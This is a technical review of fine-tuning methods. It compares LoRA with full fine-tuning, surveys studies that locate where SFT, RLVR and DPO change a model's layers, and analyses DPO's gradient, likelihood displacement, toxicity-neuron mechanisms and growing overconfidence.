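Full fine-tuning was ahead at the preset learning rates, but the two methods were equivalent after the same search was run for both. Their rates differed by a factor of ten before and after tuning, so keeping to that ratio wasn't enough. Both preset rates were too high, and LoRA was more sensitive to this. LoRA's scaling may have contributed, since the study multiplied BA by α/√r, which was 16 here, while Biderman and colleagues had used a factor of 2 with a comparable range of learning rates. Alderete and colleagues tuned the rates only for the encoder. On a matching text-generating model, full fine-tuning led by nearly three points,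 but that lead could also come from the model's settings.

### A LoRA rerun as evidence about a full training stage

Models with equal scores can differ internally and on other tasks. At rank 256, LoRA matched full fine-tuning on code, but only the LoRA model's matrices contained intruders. When Alderete and colleagues also trained the text-generating model to give a short reason after its verdict, LoRA and full fine-tuning scored 82.7% and 82.6% on the original task. On a different set of harmless prompts that look harmful, the LoRA models wrongly flagged 29% and the fully fine-tuned models 34%. A rerun that reproduces a stage's benchmark scores may therefore not reproduce the behaviour under investigation, so that behaviour has to be measured directly.

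How much a LoRA rerun reveals about the original stage depends on the result.

| Result of the LoRA rerun | What it supports | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| The behaviour appears | The stage's data and objective can produce it from that checkpoint, with a low-rank change to the adapted matrices | Whether the original run produced it through similar changes |
| The behaviour doesn't appear | Very little, unless adapters on all layers, higher ranks and other learning rates also fail | Whether full fine-tuning would produce it |
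| The behaviour disappears when part of the data is left out | LoRA needs that data to learn it | Whether full fine-tuning depends on the same data to the same degree |
| The update is strongest in certain layers or directions | Where LoRA made its changes | Where the original stage made its changes |

Experiments that leave out data are probably the best use of LoRA reruns, because both runs use LoRA and many of its peculiarities affect them equally. But this assumes that a change in the data has a similar effect under LoRA and full fine-tuning, which isn't always true. Alderete and colleagues found that adding reasons to the training answers raised accuracy by 4.0 points with LoRA but only 1.3 with full fine-tuning. The difference between these gains was larger than chance would explain, though the untuned learning rates may explain part of it. An important conclusion is worth confirming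 with at least one pair of full fine-tuning runs, on a smaller model if necessary.

A LoRA variant that follows full fine-tuning more closely could make reruns more faithful. *LoFT* (Tastan et al., 2026) describes one that also aligns the optimiser's running averages with those of full fine-tuning, and reports that it substantially narrows the performance gap. Better scores don't show that the weight changes are similar, so anyone using such a variant to replicate full fine-tuning should still compare the resulting model's singular directions with those of a fully fine-tuned model.

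If the developer has released the checkpoints from before and after the stage, an investigator can measure the size and shape of the original update without a rerun. The investigator can also use these checkpoints to test whether a low-rank change would have been enough. This involves keeping only the r terms with the largest singular values in the SVD of each matrix's ΔW, adding them to the starting weights and testing the resulting model. If the model still shows the behaviour at rank 16, a small part of the full fine-tuning update is enough to produce it. A LoRA rerun can't show this, because it may produce the same behaviour by changing the weights in different directions.

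## Finding which layers and components changed

Asking where fine-tuning changed a model can mean asking where its weights moved, where its representations differ from the original model's, or where the change matters for its new behaviour. A representation is the vector of activations that a model computes for a token at a given layer. The three answers can be different layers, even in a very small model.

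Suppose a model has eight blocks and a residual stream of only two numbers, which starts at (1, 0). Block 1 adds nothing, and each later block doubles the second number. Training changes one weight so that block 1 adds 0.01 to the second number, and leaves the other seven blocks unchanged.

| After block | Original model | Trained model | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0.01) | 1.00 |
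| 4 | (1, 0) | (1, 0.08) | 1.00 |
| 6 | (1, 0) | (1, 0.32) | 0.95 |
| 8 | (1, 0) | (1, 1.28) | 0.62 |

The weights changed only in block 1, but the representations look almost identical until the last few blocks. If the output layer uses only the first number, the predictions stay the same despite the large divergence. If it uses the second number, restoring block 1 removes the whole effect, and restoring any other block does nothing.

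### Supervised fine-tuning

The studies below mostly use "layer" for a whole block. Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, compared the public base and SFT checkpoints of Mistral-7B and four sizes of OLMo 2. They used centred kernel alignment (CKA), which scores the similarity of two sets of representations from 0 to 1. In the 32-billion-weight OLMo 2, CKA stayed above 0.98 through layer 56 and then fell to about 0.94 in the final layer. The distance between the base and SFT models' average representations was below 1 in most layers but exceeded 12 at the end. Some of that jump occurs because the vectors themselves grow sharply in the last fifth of the model.

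Changes in earlier layers may become visible only in the last layers, where the model turns its internal state into a prediction, so a late divergence doesn't show that the late weights caused it. When Zhao and colleagues tried to read the next token directly from intermediate layers of the 32B model, accuracy was below 5% for the first 50 layers, then rose above 60% on MMLU questions within the last 14.

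However, the weights in later layers did change more. In a separate fine-tuning run on the 13B model, the change in the attention matrices rose from about 0.05 in the early layers to over 0.10 in the last one. Layers with larger weight changes also had less similar representations (r = −0.79). But both quantities change steadily with depth, so they would correlate strongly whether or not one causes the other.

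Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025), in *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments*, looked for the layers that matter to performance. They trained 1,070 SFT models from 12 base models of roughly 7 to 9 billion weights, using ten datasets and both LoRA and full fine-tuning. The weight change again grew towards the output, but it correlated most strongly with benchmark improvement about 60% of the way through the model.

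These results are compatible because one layer can change most in every run while another layer's change correlates better with improvement. For example, three runs might improve a model by 1, 3 and 5 points while changing a middle layer by 2, 3 and 4 units and the last layer by 10, 9 and 10. The last layer changes more in every run, but its change has a correlation of 0 with improvement, compared with 1 for the middle layer. The middle layer's change still might not cause the improvement, since a dataset that suits the model could both raise its scores and move the middle layers further.

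Zhao and colleagues tested location more directly by training LoRA adapters in only some layers. They divided each model into five equal segments and kept the number of trainable weights nearly constant. On school mathematics, the 7B model scored 37.5% with adapters in the second segment from the input and 28% with adapters everywhere. The 13B model scored 30% with adapters in the middle three segments, 27% with adapters in all five, and 22% with adapters in the first alone. When they divided the 13B model into ten segments and tested it on recognising toxic text, it scored 47.7% with adapters in the fifth segment and 38.2% with adapters in the last.

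Putting all the trainable weights in the part of the model where weights and representations changed most therefore worked poorly. The best middle segment's advantage over training everywhere is less certain, because picking the best of many placements after seeing the scores favours lucky results.

The weight-swapping experiment is much weaker evidence. Putting SFT weights into the first fifth, the last fifth or the middle of the 13B base model changed its MMLU score by −0.1, −0.2 and +0.3 points respectively. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so the standard error of a single score is about 0.4 points, larger than any of these changes. Swapping weights can locate a behaviour only if the complete base and SFT models clearly differ in it.

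### Individual matrices

In an older study of SFT, *Understanding Layer Significance in LLM Alignment*, Shi, Lu and colleagues (2024) ranked individual matrices instead of blocks. They multiplied each matrix's weight change by a number between 0 and 1, then adjusted these numbers to keep the loss low while limiting how many matrices kept their change. Llama 2 7B has 225 such matrices, which they call layers. The top 75% of matrices were much the same for three datasets, with an overlap (the number of matrices in both sets divided by the number in either) of about 0.90.

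Two random sets that each contain 75% of the matrices would overlap by 0.60, since they share about 56% of all matrices and together cover about 94%. The 90% agreement between datasets is therefore above chance, but less striking than it first appears. The overlap between Llama 2 and Mistral was only 0.70, so a ranking from one model is of little use for predicting the ranking in another.

Shi and colleagues then froze the lowest-ranked matrices and trained the rest with LoRA. They also froze equal numbers of matrices chosen in other ways. The scores below are from MT-Bench, a chat test that GPT-4o graded.

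| Frozen matrices | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 3.98 |
| Lowest-ranked | 4.15 |
| Random, two draws | 3.96 and 3.89 |
| First | 3.71 |
| Last | 3.99 |

Freezing random matrices hardly reduced the score, so the good result from freezing the lowest-ranked ones is not strong evidence that the ranking found the matrices that matter. The ranking may still help a little, but the study also reports a score of 4.33 for the same model, data and method, so its scores vary by about as much as the gain. Training only the MLPs scored slightly higher than training only the attention matrices (3.41 against 3.31, on a different dataset). This agrees with the larger LoRA studies, though such a small gap is weak evidence by itself.

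### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

*Sparsity Curse* reports that most RLVR updates occur in the "intermediate layers", which here means all the transformer blocks, as opposed to the embedding, output and normalisation layers. Within the blocks, the amount of updating was roughly the same at every depth. This is consistent with the finding of Mukherjee and colleagues that updates were spread almost evenly across layers, so the results don't need to be explained by differences between models or algorithms.

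The low counts outside the blocks also have partly mechanical causes. Normalisation weights are often so large that rounding removes small changes. In a model with separate embedding and output matrices, an embedding row gets a gradient only when its token appears in the training text, so rows for absent tokens barely change.

The choice of measure matters more when comparing SFT studies. *Sparsity Curse* counts the weights that changed by more than 10⁻⁵, while Zhao and Harada measured the size (norm) of the change. Because SFT often changes nearly all the weights, the count can be similar at every layer even when the norm rises steeply with depth.

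The counts did show that SFT updated much of the output layer while RLVR updated little of it. The learning rates weren't matched, so this difference can't be attributed to the objective.

Two models can also change in the same layers but in different directions. *Sparsity Curse* compared pairs of RLVR models and found that the two models' updates to the same layer were nearly perpendicular. Similar amounts of change in each layer are therefore poor evidence that two models learned the same internal mechanism.

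### Freezing layers during preference training

The simplest causal test for DPO is to train some layers and freeze the rest. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2025), in *Adding Alignment Control to Language Models*, did this after applying the same SFT to two Llama base models. The table shows length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in which a language model judges answers against those of a reference model.

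| Layers trained with DPO | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | 2.83% | 3.06% |
| First layer | 9.49% | 14.94% |
| First three layers | 9.24% | 16.38% |
| Last layer | 3.52% | 4.03% |
| Last three layers | 1.85% | 4.05% |
| All layers | 11.44% | 20.16% |

In the 8B model, training the first layer alone achieved 69% of the gain from full DPO, while training the last layer alone achieved 6%. An early layer has an advantage because all the later layers can build on a small change to its output. The experiment shows that training the first layer is enough to produce much of the effect, but it doesn't show that full DPO produces the effect there. It also left out the middle layers, and the partial runs on the 8B model used ten times the learning rate of the full run.

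*Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) reports the same advantage for the first layers. Its figures for a related experiment, which adds a trainable layer before the first one, are identical to those of Zhu, Zhang and Wang, so the paper probably isn't an independent replication.

Chen, Dong and Zhang (2025) tested the middle layers in *Hierarchical Alignment*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on 10,000 preference pairs, with rank-16 adapters on the attention matrices in a window covering about a third of the layers. They ran each window three times with different seeds and measured the DPO loss on held-out pairs, which starts at 0.693.

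| Placement of adapters | Qwen loss | Llama loss |
|---|---|---|
| First window | 0.692 | 0.670 |
| Best window | 0.675 (layers 13–21 of 0–27) | 0.656 (layers 6–16 of 0–31) |
| Last window | 0.685 | 0.682 |
| Middle third | 0.677 | 0.663 |
| All layers, same number of trainable weights as the middle third | 0.686 | 0.668 |
| All layers at rank 16, about three times as many trainable weights | 0.674 | 0.655 |

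The most useful comparison is between the adapter on the middle third of the layers and the equal-sized adapter spread over all layers, because it separates the effect of location from the effect of capacity. The middle-third adapter gave a lower loss in both models. But even the largest adapter reduced the loss only slightly, so these results may show which layers learn preferences quickly more than which could learn them eventually.

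The results also depend on the set-up. In Qwen, attention adapters in the first nine layers achieved only about 7% of the loss reduction from training at every layer. Yet when Zhu, Zhang and Wang added one trainable layer before the first layer of the same base model, it matched full DPO on AlpacaEval 2, with a win rate of 25.7% against 25.2%. Their added layer included an MLP as well as attention, and they used different preference data and measured win rate instead of loss. The early part of Qwen can evidently support preference learning under some conditions.

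### Removing part of a trained update

Freezing layers during training tests what they could learn, whereas removing part of the update after training tests what the finished model depends on. Chen and colleagues used the second method on their models with adapters in every layer, switching off the adapters outside one third of the model's depth.

| Adapters kept | Loss reduction kept, Qwen | Loss reduction kept, Llama |
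|---|---|---|
| First third | 16% | 50% |
| Middle third | 76% | 65% |
| Last third | 29% | 13% |

Both columns add up to well over 100%, so the figures aren't shares of the total effect. The parts of the update overlap or interact, and keeping one third can preserve an improvement that another third would also have produced.

Removing the middle third raised the loss in both models but had no clear effect on the score that a judge model gave their answers. In Llama, removing the first third lowered that score by 0.46 on a five-point scale, though its effect on the loss was uncertain. Removing layers 9–19 lowered the score by 0.26, while removing layers 11–21 lowered it by only 0.03, even though the two ranges share nine of their eleven layers. Layers 9 and 10 may be unusually important, but the result comes from one training seed and needs replication.

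With LoRA, the experimenter partly determines where the model changes by choosing where to put the adapters. Chen and colleagues, for example, put none on the MLPs. Even when every layer has an adapter, the adapters usually all have the same rank, whereas full fine-tuning could make a high-rank change in a few layers. Shi and colleagues compared the matrices that mattered most in LoRA and in full fine-tuning on the same data, and found an overlap of 0.80 to 0.86. The overlap was about 0.91 between random seeds and would be 0.60 by chance. LoRA therefore gives only a rough guide to where full fine-tuning makes its important changes.

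### Swapping weights and copying activations

The same test can be applied to full fine-tuning by copying whole blocks from one checkpoint into another. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) compared a version of Olmo 3 7B trained with ordinary DPO with a version trained with an extra penalty at layer 17. The second version was less sycophantic (less inclined to tell users what they wanted to hear). Copying five consecutive blocks from it into the ordinary DPO model reproduced up to 76% of the reduction in sycophancy. The sets of blocks that reproduced the most ended at layer 17 or 18, where the two models' weights also differed most. Average benchmark scores stayed within 0.6 points of the ordinary DPO model's, so the swap didn't reduce sycophancy simply by damaging the model.

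This swap is well designed because the two models clearly differ in the behaviour and the researchers also checked for general damage. But it locates the effect of the extra penalty, not of DPO, and the researchers had chosen layer 17 for that penalty. It doesn't show that sycophancy always depends on those layers.

Activation patching is a related method that copies a layer's activations instead of its weights. It shows where a change is present, but not which block introduced it. In the eight-block example, where a weight swap identifies block 1 as the source, copying the trained model's stream into the original after any block reproduces the trained model's output, because the stream already contains the change from block 1.

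Chaudhury (2025), in *Alignment is Localized*, used patching to argue that preference training acts through a few middle layers. Chaudhury ran 80 preference pairs through the base and Instruct versions of Llama-3.2-1B and copied activations from one to the other, one layer at a time. Copying the Instruct model's activations into the base model increased its preference for the better answer, mainly in the middle layers, while random noise had almost no effect. At layer 9, copying only the four strongest directions worked as well as copying everything.

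The result is weak evidence about DPO. Chaudhury describes the Instruct model as the product of supervised fine-tuning but labels it DPO in one figure. Either way, comparing it with the base model can't separate the effects of the training stages. The weak effect in late layers is also puzzling. Copying the complete final-layer state at every token position should nearly reproduce the Instruct model's preferences, because only the last normalisation and the output layer remain. If copying a middle layer's state has a much larger effect, the patch may be producing behaviour that neither model normally shows.

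Copying base activations into the Instruct model, however, changed little, so the middle layers were not clearly necessary for its preferences. Chaudhury also used a regression to predict the patching effect from the distance between the two models' activations at each layer. The regression selected only layer 8, with a negative coefficient (−0.18), so pairs with larger differences at that layer tended to show smaller effects.

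### A procedure for testing a layer claim

A weight swap is the best starting point when both checkpoints are available. *Preference Tuning as Spectral Update Reorganization* (2026) treats each matrix's ΔW as a patch that an experimenter can remove or replace without altering the rest of the model. This works for both full fine-tuning and LoRA. The following procedure uses these patches to test whether a group of blocks is responsible for a behaviour.

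1. Measure the relative norm of ΔW in every matrix, and note which matrices training could not change. Use the result to choose candidate blocks.
2. Choose a behaviour on which the two complete models differ by much more than the noise. Keep some prompts aside for the final test, because the best of many candidates will look better than it is on the prompts used to select it.
3. Copy the candidate blocks from the trained model into the original, and calculate the share of the behavioural change that this reproduces:

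   share = (hybrid − original) / (trained − original)

4. Do the reverse swap by restoring the original blocks in the trained model, and measure how much of the change disappears.
5. Repeat both swaps with randomly chosen groups of the same number of blocks. Include some groups with a similar total ‖ΔW‖, since blocks that changed more may have a larger effect wherever they are.
6. Test every hybrid on unrelated tasks to detect general damage.

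For example, suppose the original model gives sycophantic answers to 60% of the prompts and the trained model to 40%. If the hybrid gives them to 48%, the candidate blocks reproduce (48 − 60)/(40 − 60) = 60% of the change. That is good evidence that these blocks matter more than others if random groups reproduce 10–20%, but not if they reproduce 50–65%. If the candidate blocks reproduce more of the change than each of 19 random groups, the probability of this happening by chance is 1 in 20, provided the experimenter chose the candidate without using the test prompts.

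The two swaps can give different results. If the candidate blocks reproduce most of the change but restoring them removes little of it, other blocks can probably produce the same behaviour. If restoring the candidate blocks removes most of the change but they reproduce little of it alone, their effect probably depends on changes elsewhere in the model.

Repeating the training run with the candidate blocks frozen tests whether training needs to update those blocks to produce the behaviour. The control freezes random groups of blocks of the same size, with the learning rate tuned separately in each case. If the behaviour still appears with the candidate blocks frozen, training can produce it by changing other parts of the model, even if the original run relied on changes to those blocks.

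## How the DPO loss changes a model

The DPO loss depends only on how far training moves two answers' probabilities apart, so training can reduce it in several ways, some of which make the preferred answer less likely than it was before.

### The gradient

Let the margin, m, be the preferred answer's log-ratio minus the rejected answer's, so that the loss for one pair is −log σ(βm). The derivative of −log σ(z) is −σ(−z), and the reference probabilities are constants, so the chain rule gives

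∇L(DPO) = −βσ(−βm) × [∇log πθ(y_w | x) − ∇log πθ(y_l | x)]

Each training step moves against the gradient, so it pushes the log-probability of the preferred answer up and that of the rejected answer down. The factor βσ(−βm) scales both pushes and shrinks as the margin m grows.

| Margin m | Scale at β = 0.1 | Scale at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| −20 (wrong direction) | 0.088 | 0.50 |
| 0 (start of training) | 0.050 | 0.25 |
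| 5 | 0.038 | 0.038 |
| 20 | 0.012 | 0.00002 |

At β = 0.1, the scale starts at 0.05 and is about 0.012 once the margin reaches 20. It then falls roughly tenfold for every further 23 units of margin but never reaches zero. With a larger β, the scale starts higher and falls faster as the margin grows. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version of the loss without this weighting could cause the model to degenerate.

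Unlike DPO, SFT has no factor that shrinks the gradient as the margin between the preferred and rejected answers grows. Ren (2025) points out in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* that the SFT gradient shrinks only token by token, as the model becomes more confident of each token in the example. SFT therefore keeps raising the probability of an answer as long as the answer contains unlikely tokens. The DPO gradient becomes small once the margin is large, even if the model would still almost never write the preferred answer.

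Adam rescales the gradients, which largely cancels any factor common to all pairs, so DPO's starting scale of 0.05 doesn't make its steps a twentieth the size of SFT's. The scale mainly determines how much each pair counts relative to the others.

For a token with probability p, the push on its score is proportional to 1 − p, whether the push is up or down. An upward push therefore weakens as p rises, while a downward push strengthens as p falls. The preferred answer's log-probability can't rise above zero, but the rejected answer's can fall without limit, and only the shared factor slows it down.

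### Why the preferred answer can lose probability

Suppose the two answers are "The total is 12" and "The total is 15". The gradients for "The total is" cancel exactly. If similar words followed the number in both answers, their gradients would cancel only in part.

Because the shared opening's log-probability cancels in the margin, the DPO loss does not penalise a drop in it. If training lowers it from −5 to −9, both answers' log-probabilities fall by 4, and neither the margin nor the loss changes. An SFT loss on the preferred answer would rise by 4.

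The average log-probability of the preferred answers can fall while the preference loss also falls. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*, and showed that it doesn't require long answers or large datasets. They trained three models with DPO on a single prompt with one-token answers, and repeated this for ten prompts. The table shows the largest average fall in the preferred token's probability during training.

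| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of preferred token | Tokens that gained include |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |

Displacement is harmless when the probability moves to another spelling of the same word, but harmful when it moves to the opposite answer. It occurs because the model scores each token by taking the dot product of a shared final hidden vector and the token's own output vector, so any change to the hidden vector affects every score.

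A made-up example with two-number vectors shows how "Yes" can gain probability. The output vectors are (2, 1) for "No", (3, 0) for "Never" and (−2, 1) for "Yes", where the first number roughly represents how negative the word is. To raise "No" relative to "Never", DPO moves the hidden vector in the direction of the output vector for "No" minus the one for "Never", which is (−1, 1).

| Hidden vector | No | Never | Yes | log(No/Never) |
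|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 3), before training | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% | 2 |
| (0, 4) | 49.5% | 0.9% | 49.5% | 4 |
| (−0.5, 4.5) | 11.9% | 0.1% | 88.0% | 5 |

The gap between "No" and "Never" widens at every step, so the loss keeps falling. But pushing the model away from "Never" also pushes it away from other negative words, and "Yes" gains the most probability.

For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derived a score that predicts which pairs cause displacement. Let H_w be the sum of the final hidden vectors over the preferred answer's tokens and H_l the same sum for the rejected answer. The centred hidden embedding similarity is

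CHES = H_w · H_l − ‖H_w‖²

A higher CHES score means that the model represents the two answers more similarly. The derivation assumes that training can move each hidden vector freely, which isn't true of a real network, so the experiments are stronger evidence. Razin and colleagues ranked the pairs in a preference dataset by CHES and trained on groups of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking. The higher the group's score, the further the probability of its preferred answers fell, and in the lowest-scoring group it rose. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other didn't predict the outcome. However, the plain CHES score partly reflects length, since it tends to be high when the rejected answer is longer.

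Displacement can cause safety training to make a model refuse fewer unsafe requests. Razin and colleagues used DPO to train two chat models to refuse such requests, using pairs of answers that each model had written. For over 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals. The refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% in Gemma-2B-IT. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores raised refusal rates. Adding an SFT term to the loss also prevented the drop, though it raised refusals less.

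Later experiments suggest that displacement is common and persistent. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found it on test data as well as training data. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) tracked individual preferred answers over four epochs. Of those that lost probability in the first epoch, 99.63% lost more in each of the next three. The figure was 4.21% with a modified loss that pulls the model more strongly towards the reference model as an answer's probability falls. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) found little decline in the probability of preferred answers under length-normalised DPO with an added SFT term, but it didn't test the same loss without that term.

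The effect of displacement depends on the task. Razin and colleagues note that DPO often improves general instruction following, where many answers are acceptable and displacement may do no harm. In mathematics, few answers are correct, so probability lost by the preferred answer is more likely to go to a wrong one. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites several studies in which DPO reduced performance on mathematics and reasoning. Anyone comparing checkpoints from before and after DPO should measure the preferred and rejected log-probabilities separately, because the margin between them doesn't show whether both have fallen.

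Ren's squeezing effect is a more general account of where the lost probability goes. Pushing one token down raises the other tokens' scores in proportion to their current probabilities, so the most likely token gains most. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 70%, 25% and 5%, and a large training step pushes down the third. The probabilities become about 81%, 18% and 1%, so the second token loses probability even though training never targeted it. In DPO, this matters most after the two answers diverge, because training then pushes down the rejected answer's tokens in contexts that the preferred answer doesn't share. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) observed this kind of concentration in the 410-million-weight Pythia model, where preferred and rejected answers both lost probability to outputs that were already likely.

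But one training step may be a poor guide to a whole run. In *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected answers from the final DPO model. At each earlier checkpoint, they calculated whether the upward and downward parts of the gradient would each make those answers more likely.

For prompts like the training data, the upward push produced most of the change, and the downward push had no clear effect. For prompts from a related dataset, the downward push at first moved the model away from its final answers and only later towards them. A similar late change appeared in two model families. Wang and colleagues conclude that the downward push acts more like a restraint early in training, so the squeezing effect of a single step shouldn't be assumed to stay constant throughout DPO.

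### Less toxic output from a model that can still produce it

The gradient describes how the loss pushes the model's output, but not which parts of the network change as a result. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2024), the founding study of that question, used DPO to make GPT-2 medium and Llama2-7B write less toxic text.

Lee and colleagues studied individual neurons in GPT-2's MLP layers. Each neuron has an input vector, which determines how strongly it activates, and an output vector, which it adds to the residual stream in proportion to its activation. They trained a linear classifier to recognise toxic comments from the model's last-layer activations, then picked the 128 neurons whose output vectors were most similar to the classifier's direction. Many of these vectors promoted swear words and insults, and subtracting one of them from the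 last layer lowered the model's toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305.

DPO lowered the score further, to 0.208, but barely changed the toxic neurons' weights. Every weight vector had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original. Instead, many tiny changes in earlier layers shifted GPT-2's residual stream away from the region where the toxic neurons activate. In Llama2, whose MLPs have gates that control how much each neuron contributes, DPO mostly turned down the toxic neurons' gates.

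Lee and colleagues then reversed the effect in GPT-2 by multiplying the input vectors of just seven toxic neurons by ten, which brought the toxicity score back to 0.458. In Llama2, where DPO had lowered the score from 0.359 to 0.138, they reversed it only partly. Reopening eight gates raised the score to 0.217, undoing 36% of DPO's reduction, and amplifying the gated signal raised it to 0.244, undoing 48%.

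This shows that DPO left the toxic neurons usable. It is weaker evidence that DPO reduced toxicity mainly by suppressing their activation, because amplifying a toxic neuron tenfold might make any model toxic. Applying the same amplification to the original GPT-2 would be a useful control.

Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, tested the silencing explanation directly. Without changing the original model's weights, they set only the 256 most toxic neurons to the average activations they have after DPO. If silencing those neurons explained DPO's effect, toxicity should have fallen almost as far as it did after DPO.

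| Model | Original | After DPO | Only toxic neurons changed | Share of DPO's effect | All toxicity-reducing neurons changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 23.9% | 0.139 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 3.1% | 0.278 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 2.5% | 0.260 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 16.5% | 0.138 |

The toxic neurons accounted for at most a quarter of the reduction. After DPO, between 52% and 58% of all MLP neurons contributed less to the toxic direction, and the rest contributed more. The overall reduction was the small difference between the total changes in these two large groups.

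Yang and colleagues sort the neurons that reduced toxicity into four groups, according to whether their output vectors point towards or away from toxicity and whether their original activations were positive or negative. Changing all four groups together matched or exceeded most of DPO's effect, as the last column of the table shows. But they selected only neurons that had moved in the helpful direction, and left out the many that had moved the other way. A large reduction in toxicity is expected from that selection, so the result supports a widely distributed effect more than four separate mechanisms. The grouping also depends on treating toxicity as a single direction. When they used three directions for GPT-2, many neurons pointed towards toxicity on one and away from it on another.

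Both studies found that DPO left the source of toxicity in place and reduced toxic output through many small changes, but they differ on how those changes work. The shift in the residual stream that Lee and colleagues found probably reduces toxicity more by affecting the output directly than by keeping a few toxic neurons from activating.

Both papers suggest that DPO's penalty for moving away from the reference model kept the changes small, but neither tested this. A low learning rate would also produce small, widespread changes under any objective. Running SFT on the non-toxic answers at the same learning rate would show whether such changes are specific to DPO.

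### Whether DPO adds a single steering vector

The consistent shift in GPT-2's residual stream suggests an even simpler description, in which DPO adds the same vector to the model's activations on every prompt. Raina, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) argue for this description in *D-STEER* and conclude that DPO changes a model's behaviour but not its beliefs.

Their derivation uses the same output layer as the "No" and "Never" example. Let h be the final hidden vector, and e_w and e_l the output vectors of the preferred and rejected next token. The normalising constant is the same for both tokens and cancels, so

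log π(w | x) − log π(l | x) = h · (e_w − e_l) = h · v

The gradient of this gap with respect to h is v. If the output vectors are frozen, training can widen the gap only by increasing h's component along v.

Raina and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B with DPO at β = 1, keeping its token embeddings frozen. They measured the shift in the final hidden vector on each held-out prompt and averaged these shifts to get a vector v*. Most shifts had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.96 with v*. In a matrix of the shifts, the second singular value was typically less than a tenth of the first. Subtracting v* from the DPO model's hidden vectors nearly restored the original model's behaviour.

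The derivation supports a much narrower claim than the conclusion. Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026), in *MetaSteer*, point out that the identity covers a single next-token comparison. For longer answers, it holds exactly only at the point where they first diverge. The vector v also depends on the two tokens, so preferring "12" to "15" gives a different direction from preferring "Sure" to "No". The formula therefore doesn't imply a direction common to all prompts, which would need separate evidence. The identity also isn't specific to DPO, since it holds for any model with this kind of output layer, however it was trained.

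The theory derives a direction v, which is a difference between token vectors, but the cosines use a measured direction v*, which is an average change in hidden vectors. The subtraction test adds little to those cosines, because if every shift is close to v*, subtracting v* must bring the hidden vector close to where it started, and the frozen output layer will then give predictions similar to the original ones. The test confirms that the shifts are similar, but it isn't independent evidence about how DPO works.

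Even when most of the shift is shared, it can also differ between prompts in important ways. At a cosine of 0.94, the part of a shift at right angles to v* is 34% as long as the whole shift. Adding a constant vector to the last hidden state changes each token's score by the same amount on every prompt, apart from the effect of the final normalisation. That could make a model more likely to begin every answer with "Sorry". To refuse only harmful requests, the model would have to rely on a distinction that the original model already made, or on the part of the shift that varies between prompts.

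When Jafari and colleagues used the DPO objective to train low-rank adapters on the attention matrices, the resulting shifts varied with the context, so the objective itself doesn't force a fixed shift. The average shift was close to that of a standard steering vector for some concepts but not others. They note that a mismatch with one steering vector doesn't rule out some other fixed direction.

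The claim about beliefs goes furthest beyond the evidence. A model predicts its next word from the final layer, so a simple change there is compatible with any amount of change in earlier layers. A changed belief could also appear as a shift along one direction. One way to test the claim would be to ask about the same fact in several indirect ways before and after DPO. An SFT model trained on the preferred answers would be a useful control, because SFT may also produce a large shared shift in the final layer.

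### Growing margins and overconfidence

Since the DPO gradient never reaches zero, a larger margin always lowers the loss. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that this makes models state falsehoods with high confidence. They define a confident error as a wrong answer whose tokens have a geometric mean probability of at least 0.95.

Their theorem covers a question about a fact that the reference model hasn't learned, so both answers start with very low probability. The derivative of the loss with respect to the margin m is −βσ(−βm), which is negative for every finite m. They infer that training drives the margin towards infinity by widening the gap between the model's top token and the runner-up until the top token has nearly all the probability.

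The inference about the margin is correct, but its growth becomes very slow under plain gradient descent because the gradient shrinks exponentially as the margin grows. Adam's rescaling may partly offset this. The inference from margin to confidence is much weaker. The DPO margin compares the model's probabilities for two given answers with the reference model's, while confidence concerns whatever answer the model writes. The margin can grow because the rejected answer becomes less likely, even if the top token's probability doesn't change. SFT's loss has no minimum at finite logits either, since −log p reaches zero only when p is exactly 1, so this doesn't set DPO apart.

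The better evidence comes from training Mistral-7B-Instruct with DPO for ten epochs and testing it on 22,267 factual questions. The top-token gap is the difference in score between the most likely token and the second most likely.

| Epoch | Accuracy | Confident errors | Top-token gap | Confident errors with capped margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.6% | 1,630 | 3.61 | 1,591 |
| 3 | 46.8% | 1,890 | 3.92 | 1,612 |
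| 5 | 45.8% | 2,045 | 4.12 | 1,610 |
| 8 | 43.8% | 2,409 | 4.38 | 1,559 |
| 10 | 42.9% | 2,137 | 4.51 | 1,480 |

Confident errors increased by about half over eight epochs. The last column is for a modified loss that stops widening a pair's margin once it reaches a limit, which is lower for prompts where the reference model is less certain. The modified loss prevented the increase and kept accuracy at about 47.6%, which is good evidence that continuing to widen the margins caused much of the harm.

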